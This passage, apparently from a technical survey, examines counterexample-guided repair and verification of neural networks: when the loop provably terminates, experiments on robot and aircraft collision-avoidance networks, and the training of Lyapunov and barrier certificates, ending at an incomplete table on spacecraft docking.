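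Each extra input doubles the number of corners, so a box with 28 inputs has 268 million. The proof therefore guarantees that the loop stops, but not that it stops soon. A model with one input has only two corners, so it doesn't need the loop. Boetius and colleagues put both constraints into a single optimisation problem and solved it directly.

The proof extends to a single neuron with a ReLU or S-shaped activation function. Such a neuron is not linear, but its output is monotonic in each input. From any worst counterexample, one can therefore move along each axis in turn without increasing g and reach a corner that is just as bad. If the verifier always breaks ties in favor of a corner, the counting argument still works.

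The argument fails with two neurons. The network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) from the previous section has its lowest output at x = 0, in the middle of the range from −1 to 1. More generally, y = max(0, x − c) + max(0, c − x) has its lowest output at x = c, and retraining can change c. The worst counterexample can therefore be at a new point in every round.

### A loop that never ends

The guarantee for linear models requires the verifier to return the *worst* counterexample, but many verifiers stop at the first one they find. Boetius and colleagues show what can go wrong using a model with a single weight, N(x) = θ − x. The property requires N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and the learner minimises |θ|, so the correct answer is θ = 1.

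The learner starts with θ = 0, for which every x above 0 is a counterexample. If the verifier returns the worst one, x = 1, the learner sets θ to 1 and the next check succeeds.

Now suppose the verifier returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. The first counterexample is 1/6, and the learner raises θ to 1/6, the smallest value that satisfies the new constraint. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and the learner raises θ to each in turn. Every counterexample is genuine because it is larger than the current θ, and every repair is exact, but θ never reaches 1/2.

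A real verifier is unlikely to produce that sequence, but choosing counterexamples at random does not fully solve the problem. If the verifier picks each counterexample uniformly between θ and 1, the gap halves on average in every round. After 20 rounds the average gap is less than a millionth, but the gap never becomes exactly 0, because the smallest repair always lands on the limit of what the new constraint allows, as the nearest acceptable output does in Zavatteri and colleagues' method. Boetius and colleagues found that, in practice, verifiers that stop at the first counterexample worked well for repair.

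### Unbounded and bounded domains

If the domain is unbounded, the loop may never stop, even if the verifier always returns a worst counterexample. Boetius and colleagues construct a network with two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real number x. The learner minimises the first output, which is 0 for every θ ≥ 0. At θ = 0, the sum is 0 for every x ≥ 0, so all these x are equally bad counterexamples. If the verifier returns x = 0, the learner can move to θ = 1. There, x = 1 is a worst counterexample, so the learner can move to θ = 2, and so on. The problem has a solution at θ = −1, but each round moves θ further from it.

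This network has an unusual structure. Boetius and colleagues found the same behaviour in a standard network, but only when they restricted the learner to changing one weight.

Most properties that researchers check in practice have bounded domains, where counterexamples cannot diverge to infinity. But the argument from corners doesn't apply to networks there either, and Boetius and colleagues (2023) left open whether the loop must stop in this case. Later work suggests that nobody has settled the question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), which applies the loop to controllers trained by trial and error, repeats that termination is not guaranteed in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 paper to say that repair by retraining has no such guarantee.

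### The argument from sample complexity

Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop stops with high probability, though they accept that it could run for ever because there are uncountably many possible inputs. They reason that piecewise-linear functions are enough to satisfy the properties they allow, so a big enough ReLU network can satisfy them too. They then appeal to the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, under which the learning problem has finite *sample complexity*, meaning that a finite number of examples is enough to learn from.

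The claim that a suitable network exists needs an extra condition. Zavatteri and colleagues require only that some function, possibly one with jumps, satisfies the property. For example, a step function satisfies "if x ≤ 0 then y ≤ 0, and if x > 0 then y ≥ 1", but the output of a ReLU network can't jump, so no network of any size satisfies this property and the loop can never succeed. Their two robot rules avoid this problem because they allow ties, so a network that always gives every action the same score satisfies both.

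Inferring termination from finite sample complexity is a bigger problem. PAC bounds apply to examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Given enough of them, a learner that fits them well will probably have a small average error on new examples from the same distribution. In the loop, however, the verifier's counterexamples depend on the current network, so the examples are not independent.

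A network with a small average error can still fail verification. If it breaks the property on one millionth of the domain, its average error may be tiny, but that region can contain infinitely many counterexamples, and a complete verifier will find one. Jha and Seshia make the same distinction between program synthesis, which requires an exact solution, and ordinary machine learning, which tolerates some mistakes.

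In the robot data, the first rule applies only when a child is close, which is the case for 2% of the data points. A network could break the rule every time it applies and still be wrong on only 2% of the data. The human ratings break the rule in 1.5% of the data, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would fail the check.

Zavatteri and colleagues give this argument in a single paragraph and leave the full theory to later work. They expect that, for some classes of property, the loop will provably converge in a number of rounds that depends on the property's size and how complex a function the network can represent. All 30 runs they report ended with a certificate, but this does not prove that every run must end.

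### Valid candidates that fail the check

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) gives separate proofs that certificates are correct and that the loop stops. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance between a system's states under which neighbouring trajectories move closer together at a known rate. A candidate metric is valid if a function h, calculated from the metric and the system's equations, is at most 0 at every state.

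Preciado's verifier calculates h at the points of a grid. Let L be a limit on how fast h can change with distance, and let τ be the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. Between grid points, h can rise by at most Lτ, so the verifier certifies a candidate only if h ≤ −Lτ at every grid point. The certificate is correct regardless of how the learner found the candidate.

The proof of termination needs much stronger assumptions. In every round, the learner must find a candidate with h ≤ −ε at all the points collected so far, where ε is at least the margin Lτ for every candidate. Every rejection must also identify a grid point where the candidate actually misses the required margin. Then, as in the argument for finitely many inputs, no grid point can be identified twice, so the number of repairs cannot exceed the number of grid points. Preciado points out that the proof does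 not cover the actual training program, which takes a fixed number of gradient steps, and that this limit on repairs can be enormous.

The size of grid needed depends on the candidate's *slack*, s*, which is how far below 0 the highest value of h lies. For a box from −B to B in n dimensions, this number of grid points per axis is sufficient:

1 + B√n · L / s*

With B = 2, L = 10 and s* = 0.1, a two-dimensional problem needs 284 points per axis, or about 81,000 in total. A six-dimensional problem needs 491 per axis, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ in total. Halving the slack roughly doubles the number per axis. If a candidate has no slack and L is above 0, the formula gives no finite number.

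A valid candidate with little slack can therefore fail the check. Suppose that Lτ is 0.1 and the highest value of h is −0.05. The candidate is valid, but the verifier rejects it if h is above −0.1 at any grid point. The points it returns are not counterexamples. If the training target is h ≤ −0.02, the candidate already meets it at every state, so the training loss on these points is 0. Gradient descent may then not change the weights, in which case the verifier rejects the same candidate in every round.

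Preciado's remedy is to set the training target slightly beyond the margin that the verifier currently requires, for example at −0.11. But the learner might meet this target by multiplying the whole metric by 3. This lowers the highest value of h to −0.15 but also triples L, so the verifier now requires −0.3. If the family of candidates allows unlimited scaling, this can continue for ever. Dividing h by a measure of the metric's size prevents this. Neither change guarantees a certificate, and neither increased the number of certificates in Preciado's matched experiments.

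Complete verifiers do not have this problem, however little slack a candidate has.

### Conditions that limit the number of rounds

A margin in training can limit the number of rounds even without a grid. Suppose the learner always achieves g ≥ ε at past counterexamples, and g never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Since g is below 0 at a new counterexample, the new point must be more than ε/L from every earlier one. A bounded domain has room for only finitely many points that far apart. With one input between 0 and 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the loop can find at most 100 counterexamples.

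This also fixes the θ − x example. With a margin of 0.01, every repair raises θ by more than 0.01, so the loop ends within 100 repairs whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. The condition is harder to meet for networks, because training may miss the margin and L may grow as the weights change. The limit on the number of repairs also rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 28 inputs and the same spacing, measured by the largest difference in any one input, the limit is 10⁵⁶.

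The limit on the number of rounds can be much lower when the constraints are linear in the weights. Preciado cites earlier work that learned polynomial Lyapunov functions for control from counterexamples and demonstrations, with proofs of convergence under different assumptions. A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so each linear constraint on its value at a counterexample rules out all coefficients on one side of a plane. A *cutting-plane* learner then proposes the centre of the remaining region. If it proposes the centre of gravity, every counterexample removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the region's volume.

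Suppose there are ten coefficients between −1 and 1, and the acceptable combinations include at least a cube with sides of 0.01. No counterexample can remove any of that cube, so the region can't shrink below the cube's volume. There can therefore be at most 115 counterexamples, however many possible inputs there are and whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. In the θ − x example, a learner that begins with the range from 0 to 1.5 first proposes 0.75. Any counterexample is larger than 0.75, so the second proposal, the middle of the remaining range, is above 1.125 and passes.

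The output of a ReLU network is linear in the weights of its last layer. The same reasoning would therefore limit the number of rounds for a loop that changes only that layer, if the postcondition is a list of linear inequalities and the set of acceptable weights has nonzero volume. When earlier layers also change, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weights is no longer flat, and the argument fails.

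Kresse and colleagues replace retraining with local changes, which lets them prove that their procedure always terminates. Their controllers divide a system's possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. When verification fails, their method, ReachECO, searches a finite list of actions for safe alternatives and changes only the cells concerned. The procedure may still end with the answer "unknown" instead of a certified controller.

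## Experiments: rounds, time and accuracy when networks are trained from data

No theorem gives a useful limit on the number of rounds for an ordinary ReLU network, so the available figures come from experiments. Two studies from the University of Padua report results for each run. Zavatteri and colleagues trained the controller of a household robot on human ratings. Muraro, in a thesis supervised by Zavatteri and Bresolin, repaired networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Every network in both studies was eventually certified, but the robot runs took from 43 seconds to 14 hours, and some networks in each study lost much of their accuracy.

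### The robot data

The ratings come from Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Mind Your Manners!*. They generated 1,000 scenes of a simulated living room, with people, children and animals in random positions. For each scene, about 15 people rated how appropriate various robot actions would be, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

Zavatteri and colleagues used 11,050 input-output pairs from this dataset. Each pair has 28 inputs that describe the scene, such as the number of people and the distance to the nearest child, and eight outputs that each score one action. The researchers scaled all inputs and outputs to between 0 and 1. They put 8,840 pairs in the training set and 1,105 each in the validation and test sets.

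The robot study describes its scores as averages over the raters, but the number of pairs suggests that they are individual ratings. Tjomsland and colleagues used 650 scenes with 9,584 individual ratings for training and validation, and another 100 scenes for testing. At 14.7 ratings per scene, all 750 scenes would give about 11,060 ratings, almost exactly the number of pairs in the robot study. If the scores are individual ratings, a random split puts ratings of the same scene in both the training set and the test set, so the test error does not measure how the network does in unfamiliar scenes. The test error also can't come close to zero, because people who rated the same scene disagreed.

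The five networks were small, with 54 to 100 hidden units. Zavatteri and colleagues trained each network at three learning rates for each of two rules, for a total of 30 runs. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. The *child rule* (P1 in the paper) requires mopping to get the lowest score when a child is near. The *comparison rule* (P2) forbids a higher score for mopping near a person than for mopping near an animal.

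### Repairing a counterexample

In the toy example, the counterexample (−3, 10) became the training pair (−3, 0). Zavatteri and colleagues compute the correction s by solving

minimise s² subject to 10 + s ≤ 0

This is a *quadratic program*, which means that the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear.

The program makes one correction to each of the eight outputs and minimises the sum of the squared corrections. Suppose that a child is near and the network scores mopping at 0.5, vacuuming at 0.3 and everything else higher. Lowering mopping to 0.3 would satisfy the child rule with a sum of 0.2² = 0.04. Moving both scores to 0.4 gives a smaller sum, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the method does that instead. The repair changes the score for vacuuming too, although that score may have been correct.

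The new label is the network's own output, changed as little as possible to satisfy the rule. No person has rated the new scene, so any other mistakes in the network's scores for it also enter the training data. Pulina and Tacchella, by contrast, could look up the correct output in a simulator.

For the comparison rule, a counterexample consists of two scenes, and the repair produces two training pairs. If mopping scores 0.5 near a person and 0.3 near an animal, both scores become 0.4.

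Solving quadratic programs took less than six seconds in total in these experiments, even in the longest run. It could take much longer for a postcondition with many alternatives joined by "or", because the solver would also have to choose which alternative to satisfy.

### Sampling around the repaired point

The method then makes 20 noisy variants of each repaired counterexample and keeps those that satisfy the postcondition. The verifier returns up to 50 counterexamples per round, so one round adds at most 50 × 21 = 1,050 pairs for the child rule and twice as many for the comparison rule.

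The noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is large for scores that run from 0 to 1. After a repair under the comparison rule, the two mopping scores are equal, so random noise should break the tie in the permitted direction about half the time. Fifty counterexamples would then yield about 1,100 new pairs. Zavatteri and colleagues plot only one run for this rule round by round, and its rounds with 50 counterexamples added between 1,064 and 1,132 pairs. If the noise is normally distributed, the two mopping scores in the surviving variants differ by 1.13 on average, which is more than the full 0-to-1 range.

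These variants probably help the loop finish. They pull the network away from the limit set by the property, where every repaired point lies. But many of them have scores below 0 or above 1, which no rater could have given.

Each round then starts again from new random weights, so the new network shares only its architecture and most of its training data with the previous one. Training runs for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and stops early if the validation error has not improved for 20 epochs.

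### Rounds and time

The table gives the number of rounds for each of the 30 runs, with the final test loss in brackets. The test loss is the mean squared difference between the network's scores and the human ratings in the test set. Before any repair it was between 0.059 and 0.066.

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Child rule, rate 0.01 | Child rule, rate 0.001 | Child rule, rate 0.0001 | Comparison rule, rate 0.01 | Comparison rule, rate 0.001 | Comparison rule, rate 0.0001 |
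|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 9 | 30 (0.067) | 65 (0.067) | 34 (0.062) | 9 (0.066) | 11 (0.078) | 136 (0.161) |
| 7 × 8 | 35 (0.067) | 16 (0.066) | 21 (0.062) | 2 (0.066) | 97 (0.113) | 8 (0.077) |
| 8 × 7 | 25 (0.066) | 22 (0.066) | 19 (0.067) | 7 (0.066) | 7 (0.068) | 4 (0.070) |
| 9 × 6 | 23 (0.066) | 34 (0.067) | 20 (0.067) | 2 (0.066) | 6 (0.068) | 5 (0.070) |
| 10 × 10 | 21 (0.066) | 41 (0.061) | 17 (0.067) | 2 (0.066) | 8 (0.068) | 62 (0.105) |

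The counts include the final, successful round, so a count of 2 means the network passed after one repair. No network passed its first check. The child rule took between 16 and 65 rounds, with a median of 23. The comparison rule took between 2 and 136, with a median of 7. The averages are much closer, at 28 and 24, because three runs for the comparison rule were very long.

The longest run took about 14 hours and 15 minutes. It added 118,480 artificial pairs to a training set that began with 8,840 human ratings, a ratio of about 13 to 1, and the test loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161. The two other runs that took more than 60 rounds for this rule also ended with much higher losses, 0.113 and 0.105. Long runs for the child rule did not have this effect. The 65-round run added 20,826 pairs, and its loss rose only from 0.059 to 0.067.

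Rounds also get slower as the dataset grows. The longest run averaged more than six minutes per round, while the shortest finished two rounds in 43 seconds.

The 30 runs took 34 hours in total, and training took about 94% of that time. Verification took at most about 5% of the time in every run but one. The exception was the 10 × 10 network trained for the child rule at a learning rate of 0.001, where verification took 5,772 of 8,863 seconds. Each check took 141 seconds on average, compared with one or two seconds for the same architecture and rule at the other learning rates. Verification time therefore depends heavily on the weights, even for networks of the same size. Training can produce weights that are faster to verify. Li and colleagues report that one drone controller was five times faster to verify when trained with certified training than with a CEGIS loop.

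### How much the robot networks still knew

Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that the child rule has little effect on the test loss, which ended between 0.061 and 0.067. The difference looks small, but they do not report the loss of a network that ignores its input and always outputs the same eight scores. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much a rise from 0.060 to 0.066 matters.

It appears to matter a lot. Of the 30 certified networks, 17 ended with a loss of 0.066 or 0.067, across all five architectures and all three learning rates. For the comparison rule, all five networks trained at the highest learning rate finished at exactly 0.066, though one had received only 14 new pairs and another 6,634. Something other than the new pairs must have raised the loss from 0.061 to 0.066 in the first of these, since 14 pairs among 8,840 can hardly have done so.

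One explanation is that these networks output almost the same scores for every scene. Deep, narrow ReLU networks can do this when all the units in some layer switch off. A network with constant outputs satisfies the comparison rule automatically, because mopping gets the same score everywhere, and it satisfies the child rule if mopping has the lowest of its eight scores. It would also be very easy to verify. The slowest network to verify had the lowest final loss of the 30, at 0.061, which fits this explanation. However, two others with a loss of 0.062 were quick to verify.

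The disagreement among raters supports the same conclusion. Tjomsland and colleagues measured how well two people's ratings of the same scene agree, using the intra-class correlation, which can be read as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes. It was 0.34 for mopping in the area around the robot but only 0.05 for carrying drinks there, and it averages about 0.15 over all the actions. If the robot study used individual ratings, even a perfect prediction of each scene's average rating would have a squared error only about 15% below that of constant scores. Constant scores have a loss of 0.067, so the best achievable loss would be about 0.057. A network whose loss rose from 0.060 to 0.066 would then have lost most of what it had learned about the scenes.

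This is an inference from the published numbers. Anyone with the networks could test it in minutes by checking how much their outputs vary from scene to scene.

Random variation makes small changes in the loss even harder to interpret. The first round does not use the rule, so the first networks trained for the two rules are repeats of the same experiment. Their test losses differ by up to 0.005, almost as much as the typical rise after certification.

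### Forty collision-avoidance networks

Muraro began with networks that were already good and changed them as little as possible. The networks come from HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and its counterpart for large manned aircraft. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at similar altitudes (eight values). As in ACAS Xu, each network scores five possible pieces of advice, but its only inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading. Together the networks take up about 2 megabytes and replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes.

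Each network had 248 hidden units in five layers. Muraro trained it on 53,792 entries from the table for 1,000 epochs, which took about 15 minutes, and then checked it with the verifier Marabou. If the network failed, Muraro repaired the counterexample with the same kind of quadratic program as in the robot study. Muraro then made 10 training points by changing the repaired outputs by at most 0.05, and trained the network on them for a single epoch, starting from the existing weights. One such round took a few seconds.

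Muraro writes that certification for one of the rules reduced accuracy by only 0.0087 "percentage points". The accuracies in the thesis are fractions, such as 0.9845, so the reduction is 0.87 percentage points. All the average losses in the text of the thesis need the same multiplying by 100, and the next table includes this correction.

| Position of the other aircraft, and advice required | Networks checked | Failed the first check | Mean rounds | Mean accuracy lost (percentage points) |
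|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, approaching from the left: strong right | 40 | 39 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| Near, approaching from the right: strong left | 40 | 5 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
| Directly ahead and approaching: anything but "clear of conflict" | 40 | 0 | – | – |
| Far away on the left: clear of conflict | 40 | 14 | 3.29 | 1.03 |
| Far away on the right: clear of conflict | 40 | 15 | 2.27 | 0.70 |
| Far away, even if in front: clear of conflict | 40 | 40 | 6.70 | 1.18 |
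| Nearby, after the advice "weak right": strong left | 8 | 8 | 44.38 | 2.02 |
| Nearby, after the advice "weak left": strong right | 8 | 8 | 45.13 | 1.31 |
| The first six rules at once | 40 | 40 | 13.93 | 1.29 |

The averages leave out networks that passed the first check, except in the top row, which includes the one that did. This affects comparisons between rows. The average for "strong left" with an aircraft on the right covers only the five networks that failed the first check, and it is higher than the average for the mirror-image rule. Averaged over all 40 networks, "strong left" took 1.6 rounds. Muraro does not explain why 39 networks failed the mirror-image rule when only five failed this one.

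Certifying the networks for six rules at once lowered their average accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6%. Because accuracy was so high to begin with, this loss more than doubled the share of wrong advice, from 1.1% to 2.4%.

Some networks lost far more accuracy. The largest drop was in a network for the previous advice "weak right", which fell from 93.62% to 84.55% after only seven rounds of certification for the rule about distant aircraft that may be in front. When Muraro certified the same network for six rules at once, including that one, it lost just 1.29 points. The harder requirement produced a more accurate network, so satisfying the property can't by itself explain the loss of accuracy.

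Part of the accuracy loss may come from the retraining itself. One network lost 1.14 points in a single round, after one epoch with 10 extra training examples among more than 53,000. Muraro would have had to train a copy of the network for one more epoch without the new examples to find out how much of that loss they caused, and the thesis reports no such control.

### Why the two sets of counts cannot be compared

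A round means something different in each study, so a median of 23 rounds in one and an average of 11 in the other are not evidence that aircraft networks are easier to certify than robot networks.

| | Robot study | Aircraft study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights in each round | New and random | Those of the previous round |
| Training per round | Up to 100 epochs | One epoch |
| New training pairs per round | Up to 1,050 or 2,100 | 10 for each rule that fails |
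| Does the count include the first check? | Yes | No, a network that passes at once counts as 0 |

In the robot study, 100 epochs on the original data take about 8,900 weight updates, while one epoch in the aircraft study takes about 420. A single robot round can therefore include about 20 times as much training, and more as the dataset grows.

The starting weights also matter. Muraro's networks usually broke a rule only in a small part of the input space, and one epoch of training leaves most of a network's behaviour unchanged. Zavatteri and colleagues draw a new network every time, which may violate the rule in places where the previous one did not, or may pass by luck.

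### What seems to affect the number of rounds

The clearest influence on the number of rounds is whether the property agrees with the training data. Muraro's two slowest rules took about 45 rounds each, while the others took between 2 and 13. The two slowest require a strong turn where the lookup table often recommends something else, so training on the original data moves the network towards violating them, while the repaired points are added only 10 at a time.

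The robot study loosely fits this pattern. Where the child rule applies, three quarters of the human ratings break it. About half break the comparison rule, which also has a lower median number of rounds. But two rules are too few to establish a trend, and a round for the comparison rule can add twice as many new pairs as a round for the child rule.

More corrections per round should also reduce the number of rounds. Neither study varied this deliberately, but Muraro's test with six rules gives some evidence. In every round, Marabou checked each rule separately, and all the repaired counterexamples were added to one training set. The networks needed 13.93 rounds on average. The average would have been 12.95 if each network had needed only as many rounds as its slowest single rule. Handling the rules one after another would have taken about 21 rounds, even if no repair undid an earlier one.

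For the comparison rule, no run at the highest learning rate took more than 9 rounds, while the runs of 62, 97 and 136 rounds all used lower rates. The highest rate may not be better, though, because the five networks trained at that rate all finished with a loss of 0.066 and may have nearly constant outputs. For the child rule, the lowest rate had the lowest median, at 20 rounds, compared with 34 for the middle rate and 25 for the highest.

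Chance probably accounts for much of the remaining variation. One of Muraro's networks took 57 rounds to satisfy a single rule but only 6 to satisfy that rule and five others. In the robot study, each combination of rule, architecture and learning rate was run only once, so a count of 136 might be typical of that combination or just bad luck. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up paper that repeating the experiments would give different numbers, because the process has several sources of randomness. Repeating each run ten times would show how much the results vary.

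### Later work

In the same follow-up paper, Zavatteri and colleagues call the number of rounds the most important bottleneck, since every round involves training, verification and repair. They propose adding a penalty to the training objective for violating the property, so that the first network is already close to satisfying it. They also list collision avoidance and handling several properties at once as next steps. Muraro's thesis addresses both but does not test the penalty.

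Another Padua thesis, Veronese's *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Airborne Collision Avoidance* (2025–26), uses the same loop for a different purpose, trying to train a neural barrier certificate for a remotely controlled aircraft. The verifier has to prove a claim about how the aircraft moves over time, whereas Muraro's rules concern one piece of advice at a time.

Properties like the comparison rule relate the network's outputs for two different inputs. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, describe a framework that enforces such properties over the whole input space with full guarantees. They tested it on monotonicity, robustness and individual fairness, and report that it scales well as networks become more complex. The largest network in the robot study had 100 hidden units, and Zavatteri and colleagues write that they kept their networks small to limit the computation.

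## Experiments: which counterexamples and which training methods work best

The two Padua studies differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from their counts which design choices matter. The few experiments that change one choice and hold the rest fixed suggest that a counterexample found quickly is usually more useful than the worst one. They also suggest that details of the training rule matter less than how finely the verifier checks and how large a region one network has to cover.

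### The worst counterexample or the first one found

In theory, the loop is safer with a verifier that returns the worst counterexample, because with any other kind it can run forever, even on a linear model. Boetius and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They modified the ERAN verifier to run in two modes. One stops at the first counterexample it finds, and the other searches until it finds the input that violates the property most.

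Everything else stayed the same, including the repair method and the use of one counterexample per round. The test cases were 50 repairs of a handwritten-digit classifier, 34 of ACAS Xu networks, 100 of a small network that predicts whether two particles collide, and 50 of networks from a database index.

Using the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds but more time overall on the digit and ACAS Xu networks. With a limit of three hours per repair, the first-found mode repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks, while the worst-case mode repaired 28 and timed out on the other six. On the digit classifier, the success rate was 100% for the first-found mode and 96% for the worst-case mode. The median accuracy of the repaired networks differed by at most 0.1 percentage points between the modes. On the two smaller kinds of network, the modes' times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

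Searching for the worst counterexample takes longer because the verifier has to cover the whole domain in every round, even when violations are widespread, whereas a verifier that stops early has to do so only in the last round, when no violations remain.

Repairs failed because time ran out or because the repair step could not remove a counterexample. None of the failed repairs took unusually many rounds, so the endless sequences of rounds that the theory allows did not appear.

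These timings date from 2023 and depend on how long the search for the worst point takes. In Preciado's 2026 loop, the verifier evaluates every point of a grid before it rejects a candidate, so it can return the 60 worst points with almost no extra computation. The trade-off that Boetius and colleagues measured largely disappears in this case.

### Running a falsifier first

Boetius and colleagues also tried running a falsifier until it found no more violations, and only then calling the verifier. Their first falsifier, BIM, starts from ten random inputs and follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation. On the digit classifier, it was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations than the verifier's first-found mode. Repair with BIM was fastest in 70% of the cases, and repair with the first-found verifier alone was fastest in 26%.

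BIM generally found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks, although all 34 networks had them. A second falsifier, SpecAttack, found them about ten times faster than the verifier. Total time fell by a smaller factor, because SpecAttack sometimes led to more rounds and sometimes left a final network that took longer to verify. SpecAttack did not help on the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs instead of five, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

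Running a falsifier first, as α,β-CROWN also does, cannot weaken the certificate, because the final verdict still comes from the verifier.

### Linear models that need no loop

For linear models the loop can be unnecessary, as the theory section explained, and Boetius and colleagues measured how much worse the results are when it is used anyway. Their models belong to a database index that predicts where a number stands in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. A small network assigns each number to one of ten linear models, which predicts the number's position. The property requires every prediction to be within a fixed number of places of the true position. The table shows how many of 100 such linear models satisfied the property in the end, including those that satisfied it from the start.

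| Method | Within 100 places | Within 150 places |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (adds counterexamples to the data and refits) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair (penalises violations during training) | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming (solves for the best valid line directly) | 72% | 97% |

Quadratic programming finds a valid line whenever one exists, apart from a small numerical margin. Its 72% success rate is therefore close to the limit for any method, and most of the remaining 28 models cannot be repaired. SpecRepair succeeded on about four fifths of the repairable models and Ouroboros on about two fifths.

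The gap between the two loops, Ouroboros and SpecRepair, is harder to interpret because Boetius and colleagues allowed Ouroboros five rounds and SpecRepair two, and wrote their own version of Ouroboros because its code was not public. Even so, Ouroboros failed on many models that had a solution. It fits the line by least squares, which lowers the average error but can leave individual predictions outside the limit.

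### A network that serves as the proof

When the loop trains a neural certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, repairs do not reduce accuracy because there are no human labels to match. Any function that meets the conditions is acceptable, but the verifier needs the system's equations.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a system of two variables:

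dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y

Its resting point is (0, 0), and the researchers want a Lyapunov function for the disc of radius 100 around it. Their network has two hidden units that square their inputs, so it computes

V(x, y) = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)²

V is 0 at the resting point for any weights. At every other point of the disc, V must be positive and must fall as the system moves. The equations give its rate of change exactly as (∂V/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂V/∂y)(dy/dt).

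The obvious candidate, V = x² + y², fails because its rate of change, −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², can be positive. At x = 10, y = 2, it is +192. Giving y much more weight fixes this. For V = x² + 2,500y², the rate is −2x²(1 − y) − 5,000y². If y is at most 1, neither term is positive, and both are zero only at the resting point. Because x² is below 10,000 and y − 1 is at most y²/4, the first term is smaller than 5,000y² when y is above 1, so the sum is negative there too.

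The loop has to find weights of this kind without such an argument. In the first round, Abate and colleagues trained the network to satisfy both conditions at a set of random points, and the solver Z3 found another point where it failed. They added that point to the training set and retrained, and Z3 found a second. It found none for the third network. Z3 is sound and complete for polynomial conditions like these, so this proves that the third network satisfies both conditions on the whole disc.

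After each counterexample, the method also adds 20 random points from its neighbourhood. Without them, the learner tends to fix one point at a time, which can produce a long series of counterexamples close together.

Larger discs and deeper networks made the search harder. Abate and colleagues tried 11 network shapes on six discs, with a limit of 100 rounds and 30 seconds for verification. Of the 66 combinations, 51 succeeded. For discs of radius 100 or more, networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 17 of 18 cases and those with two hidden layers in 1 of 15. The second hidden layer squares a second time, which gives polynomials of degree four instead of two and probably explains much of the difference.

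They also compared their method with three others, but on different domains. For the system above, their method took 12 seconds on a disc of radius 500, while a similar method, Neural Lyapunov Control, took 6 seconds on a ring between radii 0.1 and 1. Their method was faster on the other three systems, despite the larger domains. However, the 12 seconds was the fastest time among the 11 network shapes at that radius and excludes the time spent on the other ten.

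### More properties, and a network that cannot succeed

A Lyapunov function on a disc guarantees convergence only from some smaller region around the resting point, because the system may still leave the disc. From x = 99, y = 10, the system above leaves at once, because x is growing at a rate of 891. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) therefore treats convergence from a given set of starting states as a separate property with its own certificate.

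Their tool, Fossil, runs the same kind of loop for seven properties, up from two in its first version. It can also train a controller at the same time as the certificate. One of the new properties is *reach while avoid*, which requires the system to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe region. It does not restrict what happens afterwards, so the system may then leave the goal and enter the unsafe region, which two stronger properties rule out.

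Fossil stops when it finds a proof or runs out of time, and a timeout may mean that no network of the chosen shape can work. In one of the tool's introductory examples, the system is du/dt = v − u³ and dv/dt = −u, and the suggested network has one layer of squaring units, so V always has the form au² + 2buv + cv². Where u = 0, the rate of change of V is 2bv², so b must be negative. But where v = 0, the rate is −2au⁴ − 2bu², which is positive near the resting point if b is negative. No choice of weights meets the strict conditions that Abate and colleagues use, so a loop that required them at every point could never find a proof. The loop would need a different network or a check that leaves out a small area around the resting point.

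### A spacecraft that learned to dock

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied the loop to a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another. They first trained a controller by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes in simulation. They then trained it together with a certificate and used Marabou to search for counterexamples. The controller had 40 hidden units and the certificate had 60.

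The certificate V must be at most 1 at every starting position and slightly above 1 in every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal with V at most 1, each time step must lower V by at least 0.0000001. The spacecraft then cannot become unsafe before it docks, and V cannot fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually dock. The proof gives no useful limit on the docking time. If V could fall as far as −10, the proof would allow 110 million steps, while similar controllers docked in about 50 to 60 steps on average in simulation.

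Mandal and colleagues first tested a technique they call filtering, which fixes the value of V in the goal and in unsafe states so that the network has to learn only the states in between. They compared filtered and ordinary certificates on five starting regions, with five runs each and a limit of 12 hours per run. They implemented both versions themselves and used the same verifier, so the comparison is well matched. The ordinary version succeeded once in 25 runs, on the smallest region. The filtered version succeeded in all five runs for starting positions up to 2 metres from the target in each direction, in two of five runs for 3 metres, and never for 4 or 5 metres.

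They then divided the task into stages. A controller for a large region only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous controller takes over. The table shows some of the results.

| Largest starting distance in each direction | Stages | Successful runs | Mean rounds in the last stage | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
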